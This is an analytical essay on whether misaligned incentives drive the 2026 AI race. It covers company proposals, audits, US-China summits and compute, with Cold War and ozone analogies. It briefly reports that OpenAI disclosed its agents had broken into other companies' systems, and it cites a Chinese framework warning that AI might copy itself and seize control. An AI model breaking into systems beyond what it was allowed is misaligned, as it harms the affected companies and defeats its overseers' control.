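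Amodei has long argued that a careful company can change its rivals' incentives without a law. He calls this a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could spread practices that help with hiring and are easy to adopt. It is less likely to persuade companies to accept a long delay, which would hurt them far more than losing a few recruits. Amodei now wants the law to require safety measures because he sees no other way to make every company comply, which is a concession to the view that misaligned incentives drive the race.

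The companies act as they do partly because they know the risks and accept them. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is undesirable as well as infeasible, because the benefits are great and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So even with a perfect agreement, neither company would give up on advanced AI. Competition explains only why they are developing it faster than they say they would like.

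Coxon and Hubinger had both worked at Anthropic and agreed about the danger, but one left and the other stayed. They disagreed about whether the company was behaving responsibly, and an estimate of the overall risk can't settle that question.

### Did they lobby for limits?

For years, the companies' lobbying was evidence against the view that misaligned incentives drive the race. Before June 2026, no leading developer had explicitly called for a coordinated way to pause, so a sceptic could fairly have concluded that the companies were content with their speed. They may have had good reason to be content, since the people who run them would benefit from faster progress but would also die in a catastrophe. The pace that suits them might therefore be close to the pace that suits everyone.

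The companies came much closer to passing the test in 2026. Altman discussed the need to slow down with White House officials in July and asked the UN Security Council for shared standards in September. Amodei proposed a law that would let the government stop Anthropic from training a model. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he also supports letting individual states pass stricter rules than the federal ones in most areas, and keeping companies that follow the rules liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted an easy law would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

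The proposed speed limit is modest compared with the stated fear. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait for every improvement in a model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Amodei wrote in September that a year or two would make a great difference. He would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially and block training that looked too dangerous, so the law could delay progress by more than the initial 60 to 90 days suggests. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

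OpenAI's proposal is harder to see as lobbying for restraint, because it includes no numerical limits, inspector or penalties. Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a short commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal might still help start negotiations, and a company that wanted others to help draft the limits might leave them blank on purpose.

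Public proposals are also only part of lobbying. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, responded to the September warnings by pointing out that technology companies have long paid lobbyists and trade associations to work against what the companies say in public. To pass the test fully, the companies would have to spend money and lobby for a particular bill that slows them down. The three bills that Mowshowitz lists as Amodei's policy requests are part of Amodei's answer to the worry about China, and are meant to hold back China rather than Anthropic.

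American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, and a joint decision by AI companies to delay products could look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter companies even from cooperation that would clearly do good. The problem is most acute for a coordinated pause, according to Lawfare. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Because of this legal risk, the lack of a private agreement is weak evidence that the companies don't want one, but the risk doesn't stop a company from asking for a law.

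In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no new law and the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House.

### Cheap talk and regulatory capture

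Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker can make it without giving anything up and it binds nobody. Many of the statements of 2026 were cheap talk. A developer that intends to race also wants its rivals to slow down, so it would say the same things about restraint as a developer that meant them. Martin writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, and words can't provide that assurance.

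Embedded evaluators are more convincing, because they would be much more awkward for a company that planned to cheat than for one that didn't. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose enormous fines. He also argues that pay would be a problem. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's backers paid them the same as those employees, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check, and he compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

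Karpf's objection is strong against voluntary evaluators, and Amodei's November proposal for a law making evaluators compulsory partly answers it. Who pays them would still matter, because a legal requirement does not make an evaluator independent of the company it evaluates.

The other common accusation is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious regulatory capture. He argues that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a business with many small custom models cannot. Suppose an audit cost $1 million per model. A leading developer would hardly notice, but a small firm that had adapted 50 models for its customers would owe $50 million. VandeHei and Allen point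 out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

Karpf criticizes from the opposite political direction. He wants the government to regulate AI more aggressively and thinks it is a mistake to let the companies design the rules. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that his worries come second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing the race, and a slowdown that affected every company equally would keep it ahead. This doesn't explain why the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI division and xAI, who had less of a lead to protect, also agreed that progress should slow, but they gave up nothing by agreeing.

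Even if the critics are right that Anthropic would profit from the law it wants, the law could still make AI safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, common rules can also benefit every firm. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. The incentive diagnosis predicts this kind of self-interested support, so a profit motive behind a proposal doesn't refute the proposal.

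The rules would hold back different companies. The cost of audits falls hardest on small companies, as Sacks says, unless the law exempts models far from the frontier. A waiting period could instead hold back the leader. Anthropic's voluntary version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so companies that are catching up would not have to wait. If Congress copied that condition, the leading company would have to wait after every major advance while its rivals closed the gap. A leader would be foolish to ask for such a law unless it expected to lose the lead or cared about something besides keeping it.

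## What the United States and China have said and done

The plans that Altman and Amodei published depend on the US government and ultimately on a deal with China. Neither government wanted a slowdown in 2026. A government might refuse to slow down because it thinks the danger is small, expects its rival to keep racing regardless, or thinks leading in AI is worth the danger. Officials rarely say which reason is theirs, and President Trump has given versions of all three.

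### Trump and Vance on the calls for a slowdown

The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, Trump said at a golf tournament in Ireland that the dire warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were making claims about things that wouldn't happen, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He acknowledged that AI needed some regulation, but PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he gave no specifics and did not want to lose the edge to China.

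On 14 September, Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* quotes another of his replies, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that he called the whole push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China.

In Trump's account, the danger is small, the prize is enormous and restraint helps the rival. Any one of these would be enough to justify racing, so it is hard to tell which matters to him. If he came to believe the warnings, he would still have the other two reasons. In the threshold model, a large enough prize can cancel the effect of a warning, and someone who thinks winning at AI means winning outright sees a very large prize. Trump was also about to host President Xi Jinping in Washington. He had a reason to sound more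 confident than he was, because admitting that the United States wanted to slow down would have weakened his position in those talks.

Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). Yudkowsky and Soares think that companies trapped in a race should be doing this. But Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' worries as overblown or self-serving.

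Vance had answered the underlying question more directly in May 2025, when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves enslaved to AI that China controlled. He was describing the incentive problem. He didn't dispute that AI might get out of control, but he worried about what China would do and how terrible it would be to lose. The more he fears losing, the more certain he needs to be that China is pausing before he would pause.

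### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, two weeks after dismissing guardrails, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. The name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition. American officials who talk about the risks of superintelligence may therefore mean the risks of ordinary chatbots.

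The accord is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, the auditors can learn how a company works but have no common standard to judge it against. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, so Karpf's doubts about the independence of Anthropic's evaluators apply here too.

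The accord is some evidence that the administration doesn't deny the risk outright, since a government sure that nothing could go wrong would have little need for safety teams and auditors. It isn't strong evidence, because the accord barely slows the companies and gave the administration an answer to its critics five weeks before the midterm elections. The accord is consistent with a government that accepts part of the danger but considers staying ahead more important. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that at the Washington summit a few days before the accord, Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

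The administration also has limited means of measuring the danger. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race", says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood. Many of the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 complained about officials' lack of technical expertise. But being unable to measure a risk is different from believing that it is low. A government could treat its uncertainty as a reason for caution, as regulators do with an untested drug. Trump went from uncertainty to claiming, without support from any test, that the bad outcomes won't happen.

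According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the talks with China, told CNBC in November that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Bessent accepts that AI is dangerous and concludes that the United States should go faster, because the danger he has in mind comes from Chinese AI. Players in Tan's model reason the same way. More evidence of what hostile users can do with AI would strengthen his case, while evidence that American companies can lose control of their own systems would weaken it. OpenAI provided evidence of the second kind in July, when it disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Less than two months later, Trump called the warnings exaggerated.

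The three explanations therefore fit different people in the same administration. Trump mostly denies the danger, Bessent accepts a version of it that gives the United States a reason to race, and Vance has said that fear of China might prevent a pause even if AI were getting out of control. Nobody senior in Washington has said that loss of control is likely and that the United States should run the risk anyway. The heads of the AI companies have come much closer to saying that, so there is better evidence that misaligned incentives drive the companies than that they drive the US government.

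### What Chinese officials say about control

Chinese officials have been more explicit about loss of control, at least on paper. In September 2024 a national standards committee said in its AI Safety Governance Framework that nobody could rule out future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. A 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that countries shouldn't step on the accelerator before they had the brakes under control. Three months later Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks.

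Xi returned to this theme with Trump in Washington, saying that AI should stay "under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he made the same appeal in Shenzhen in November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

Economists would call these statements cheap talk, because making them doesn't commit a country to anything. A country that is behind in AI would like the leader to accept international rules, however dangerous it thinks AI is. In China, "control" can also mean control over political content, because the rules for chatbots require them to uphold core socialist values. A system could follow those rules, never criticizing the Party, and still escape its developers' control.

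When American companies proposed slowing down, Beijing didn't take up the offer. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. Forlini writes in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) that many in China saw the proposals as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and Hsiao reports that Chinese state media called them a containment strategy.

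That is only partly a misperception. The July open letter and Pachocki both gave safety as their reason, and nothing that those involved did in 2026 suggests that they were secretly working against China. But Amodei's plan would have democracies coordinate first and approach authoritarian states afterwards, and he supports bills meant to hold China back. A pause that binds both sides equally also keeps the leader in front. As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the laggard has to fear catastrophe more than the frontrunner does before it will pause. Even if the Chinese government agreed with Amodei about every risk, it could still turn down his terms.

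### Is China racing to AGI at all?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach AGI or superintelligence first and use it to dominate the United States. China competes in AI, as it does in electric cars and batteries. But the common belief that it is racing for a decisive advantage comes largely from American companies and officials, and could become self-fulfilling if it persuades the Chinese government that it has to race for one.

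National policy mostly supports him. In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan, whose headline targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the competition would be unlikely to measure its progress by adoption. The Politburo did call for attention to AGI in April 2023, but the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe the chatbots of that year.

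Chinese companies have announced the same ambitions as American ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said since 2023 that the company's goal is AGI, and in 2024 he said its main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025. That September, he described AGI as a starting point on the way to artificial superintelligence.

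William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argue in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that adopting AI throughout a city's factories and public services could be another route to AGI, because the systems would learn from the real world.

The company statements show that someone in China is trying to build AGI. They don't show that the state has made it a national race, just as Altman's ambitions in 2016 didn't show that the Obama administration had done so. However, Beijing has more power than Washington to direct a company's money and chips, and it could adopt DeepSeek's goal fairly quickly. Nearly all of this evidence also predates 2026, when AI began to speed up its own development. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore stronger as a correction to what American officials believed in 2025 than as a forecast of what China will do.

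How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on whether China would keep advancing by itself. A country that advances mainly by learning from the leader slows down when the leader does, because it has fewer published methods to copy and fewer strong models whose answers it can train on. If China is in that position, an American slowdown would lose less of the lead than Trump supposes, but it would lose more if DeepSeek and Alibaba can reach AGI on their own.

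### Seven percent

On 6 November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. It estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips, because Huawei makes far fewer than the American company Nvidia. Huawei's best chips also use more energy for the same work.

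The Chinese site has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, so the American site is about 14 times as large. The Chinese site would take nearly four years to reach Colossus 2's current capacity if it doubled every year, and just under two if it quadrupled every year. The American site would presumably have grown in the meantime.

Bessent agrees about the chips, and said in November that China was probably many years behind in building its own. But in the same interview he argued that American labs must not lose their lead. As with the supposed missile gap of the Cold War, officials can fear being overtaken even when their own government's information suggests otherwise.

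However, the estimate compares only two buildings, and a country can train AI in many. It leaves out the rest of China's computing power and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November. It also doesn't measure how well a lab uses its chips. The best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones despite the shortage, partly because matching an existing level of capability can take less computing power than reaching it first. A smaller data centre may still be large enough to build something dangerous, and nobody knows how much computing power that would take.

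The comparison is most useful against the claim that the United States has no time to spare. A leader can delay by about the length of its lead before a rival working at full speed catches up. Lifland estimated that Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If the American lead is six months and Chinese labs don't slow down at all, the law would use up a third of that lead. An official who rejects the law because of China must believe that the lead is much shorter, that it is worth more than the added safety, or that the waiting period would soon grow. A delay of a year or two would exceed a six-month lead, so it would require China's cooperation.

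In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a large lead makes restraint easier. The American government has so far treated its lead as something to extend rather than as a chance for restraint. That makes much more sense for a government that wants to win the race than for one that only fears losing it.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. AI came up as part of a wider bargain over tariffs, farm goods and chips. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations before the Washington summit. Altman told Fortune that the two presidents could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

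The United States and China settled for much less, agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology super intelligence. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one calls it AI throughout.

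Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Each government also has reasons not to report an accident, since doing so reveals what its labs are working on and how poorly they protect it.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could do more than the hotline, because a Chinese lab that can run the same test as an American one doesn't have to take an American warning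 on trust. The need for trust was the obstacle in the model of early warnings between rivals.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but Bessent described the outcome more narrowly the next day. He also said that competition wouldn't affect the military agreement, and he is probably right, because keeping a person in the chain of command doesn't slow a lab. But the agreement would be hard to verify. An inspector can count chips in a data centre but can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's proposal.

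In September 2026, the two governments went from rejecting talk of a slowdown to setting up a dialogue within about two weeks, after American companies had disclosed accidents and their leaders had asked for help. Both presidents also wanted to keep relations calm. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a hug at the airport and Trump's assurance that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

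The main obstacle to a larger deal was the value each side puts on its position. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The chip restrictions of 16 November came three days before the Shenzhen meeting and confirmed Beijing's suspicions. They may well slow China's AI, but they make it harder to persuade China that the United States wants both countries to slow down. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and could help the two sides build trust.

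None of the agreements would show either government whether the other is holding back, because neither has promised to. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Trump and Xi, who are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, have never publicly made each other that offer. Making it would carry little risk, since it binds nobody until the other side accepts and inspectors can check compliance. Until one of them makes it, nobody can tell whether the two countries are in a stag hunt, in which the offer could succeed, or whether one of them would race even if the other had stopped.

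## Earlier cases in which a danger or a rival became better understood

In four earlier cases, governments or companies learned that they had been wrong about a rival or a danger, and records show what they did next. Nazi Germany's atomic programme and the Soviet missile force of 1961 both turned out to be much weaker than Americans had feared. In the other two, experts showed that something apparently harmless was dangerous, and treaties followed on missile defences in 1972 and on the ozone layer in 1987. If the payoffs changed at about the same time as the beliefs, though, the new knowledge may have contributed less to these responses.

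### Germany had no bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared Germany would build one first. But according to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into a large industrial programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered an intelligence mission called Alsos to find out how far the Germans had got.

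Evidence about Germany's atomic program came from Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, as saying that documents there proved Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research.

The project went on. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined it to deter Hitler from using a bomb, sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

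In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls why others stayed on the bomb project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how their work was used. Only the fear for careers resembles the incentive diagnosis.

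The government's incentives had also changed. Japan was still fighting, and the Soviet Union was becoming a rival. Four decades later, Rotblat wrote that Groves had said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words. But the project had never had a clear condition for stopping. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that the June 1942 report on which Roosevelt approved full production predicted the weapon's power and completion date but did not state its purpose.

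Rotblat worked on the bomb only to keep Germany from getting it first, and he stopped when Germany dropped out of the race. The US government continued, but it was still at war with Japan, so its decision is weaker evidence that states keep racing after a rival drops out. American officials were right about Germany, but this didn't make them good judges of the next rival. Houghton recounts that their experts thought a Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1953, and the Soviet Union beat that date by almost four years.

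### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans began to fear a "missile gap" that would let the Soviets destroy US bombers on the ground. A US intelligence estimate from early 1960 forecast 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 (reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*).

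Little evidence supported that number, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting of mass production. The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA. In 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, also told the Americans that Khrushchev was bluffing, and the estimates fell quickly.

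| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs ready in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs ready later |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of early 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 in mid-1963 |
| CIA view, May 1961 | 50–100 | 200–400 in mid-1964 |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 in mid-1963 |
| Later evidence | 4 | 105–120 in October 1963 |

The May figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The figure of four comes from historians on a panel recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The last figure, in a document published by the Office of the Historian, is itself an American estimate, but by then analysts had much better photographs.

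The missile gap is also a good example of motivated belief. In 1960 the Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, the CIA expected 150 and the Air Force 200. Bird and Bird note that the armed services knew these forecasts would affect their budgets. The Air Force stood to get more missiles of its own if the threat was large, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because their motives were obvious. Satellite photographs then persuaded almost everybody except the Air Force, which still insisted in September 1961 that the Soviets had had about 50 launchers that summer.

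Better information did not stop the American build-up. That same month, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* that the United States already had 42 ICBMs and another 80 missiles in submarines. He expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964 and recommended about 850 American ones by the same date. He was still using an outdated figure of 25 to 50 for current Soviet launchers, but even by his own numbers the United States would have at least twice as many missiles as its rival. By September 1967, it had 1,000 Minuteman ICBM launchers and 656 launchers in submarines, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967).

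The draft shows why the correction mattered so little. McNamara wanted enough weapons to survive a Soviet attack, strike Soviet military sites and still hold back a force that could destroy Soviet cities. His list for 1965 had 1,200 to 1,700 targets. Removing every ICBM site would still have left at least 900, including bomber bases, air defences and missiles aimed at Europe. He also wanted to guard against a future Soviet build-up, since a new Minuteman took about 26 months from order to readiness. This second reason is less convincing because in the same memo he was confident of detecting a larger Soviet programme in time to respond.

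Politics also pushed up the number of missiles. The historian Timothy Naftali told the JFK Library panel that when Kennedy asked why the country needed so many, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk being behind in four years. The armed services were asking for nearly 3,600 ICBMs and submarine missiles by 1967, while McNamara proposed about 1,900. McNamara replied that the extra weapons would cost about $10 billion and achieve little. In his middle scenario for 1965, either his force or the services' would destroy 80 percent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities.

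Taylor, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961), reported that the armed services found McNamara's programme too small and some of Kennedy's staff found it too big. Two years later, the plan was for 1,200 Minutemen, but the adviser Carl Kaysen believed that 950 could do almost the same job, according to Smith, in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*. The final figure of 1,000 was closer to Kaysen's. Knowing that the missile gap was a myth may well have helped McNamara resist the Air Force, so the correction probably made the build-up smaller than it would otherwise have been.

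The correction also changed Soviet behavior for the worse. In October 1961 the deputy defense secretary announced that the United States was ahead. The Kennedys had a private channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali found no sign that anyone proposed using it to tell him they knew he was bluffing. Khrushchev had exaggerated his strength because he feared an American attack. Once exposed, he put more pressure on the United States around the world, which Naftali believes led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The models of information about rivals discussed earlier omit this effect, because their players do not bluff or react to being exposed.

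### Why both sides gave up missile defences

The next mistake was to misjudge how a rival would respond to missile defenses, which seem to threaten nobody. Each superpower deterred the other by being able to strike back after an attack. A country that could shoot down the retaliating missiles might be tempted to strike first, so its rival would build more missiles to get through, leaving both sides poorer and no safer.

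In *The Emergence of Cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) argues that this idea changed what both governments wanted. He credits the change to an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what to do about it. American strategists and scientists developed the theory in the 1950s and early 1960s, and some of them brought it into Kennedy's government. Others explained it to Soviet scientists at meetings such as the Pugwash conferences, which Rotblat helped found.

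In June 1967 McNamara put the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in New Jersey. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. On 26 May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site per country.

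If Adler is right, each side at first wanted defences whatever the other did, and experts led both to prefer that neither had them. That would be the best historical support for the hope that understanding alone can end a race.

But cost and parity could explain the treaty almost as well. The defences were expensive and did not work very well, and both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile, which made it cheaper to enlarge an attack than to stop one. The Soviets had also caught up. In 1967 they were well behind in long-range missiles, and a freeze would have kept them there. By 1972 they had more ICBM launchers than the United States, although the Americans led in warheads. The National Security Archive notes that neither superpower wanted to be in an inferior position.

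The timing favours missile parity over McNamara's argument against missile defences as the reason the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. His argument was much the same in 1967, when Kosygin resisted it, as in 1972, when Kosygin's government signed, but by then the Soviet Union had more missiles. Adler's defenders can reply that ideas take years to spread through a government, and the evidence cannot rule that out.

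On 18 September 1967, McNamara warned that a heavy American missile defence would drive the Soviets to enlarge their missile force, but then announced a lighter one aimed at China, according to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing him, citing a Soviet system called Tallinn as proof of hostile intent. Later intelligence showed that Tallinn was weak and no major threat to American retaliation, according to a history by the Office of the Historian.

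Cost alone cannot explain the treaty, because a government that merely thought defences were a waste of money could have stopped building them without asking for anything in return. Each side also wanted to keep the other from building them, and the experts had a proposal ready that gave both what they needed. Satellites could check compliance, because missile defences needed huge radars that took years to build. They had earlier ended the missile gap without ending the build-up, but they helped here, when both sides had something to gain from being watched.

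The treaty limited only defences, and both countries went on adding warheads. It ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller powers. By then, US leaders had a different enemy in mind and saw the payoffs differently.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. Ozone shields the ground from radiation that causes skin cancer.

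DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop if credible evidence showed that they were harmful. It disputed the evidence for years, and dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely. In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. In September 1986, DuPont came out in favour of international limits.

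A year later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. In the climate threshold experiments, uncertainty about where disaster begins destroyed cooperation, but cutting CFCs cost little enough that governments agreed to it without waiting for proof.

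DuPont's reversal in March 1988 comes closest to isolating the effect of new evidence, because its costs and customers can hardly have changed in the three weeks it took. On 4 March its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

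Still, DuPont might not have moved so fast if stopping had been expensive. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and the Protocol was already set to eliminate half the market. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could offer substitutes in about five years if regulation created a demand for them. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so customers would buy them only if nobody could sell CFCs. A ban was therefore less of a threat to DuPont than to a rival with no substitute.

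The United States had an even stronger reason to act. Scott Barrett, the economist behind the threshold experiments, reproduces the government's cost-benefit figures in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

| What happens | Cost to the United States | Benefit to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts CFCs alone | $21 billion | $1,373 billion |
| Countries follow the Montreal Protocol | $21 billion | $3,575 billion |

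Most of the benefit came from preventing cancer deaths over more than a century, so the exact totals depend on debatable assumptions. But for the United States, acting alone was worth about 65 times its cost. Learning the truth was so effective in changing American policy because, once officials believed the science, they had reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, and so were in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

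Poorer countries, by contrast, wanted cheap refrigerators and had used few CFCs so far. Barrett argues that the Protocol succeeded by changing their incentives. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later extended this to some products containing them. The treaty took effect only after countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members did not have to act alone. From 1990, richer members also paid the extra costs of developing countries.

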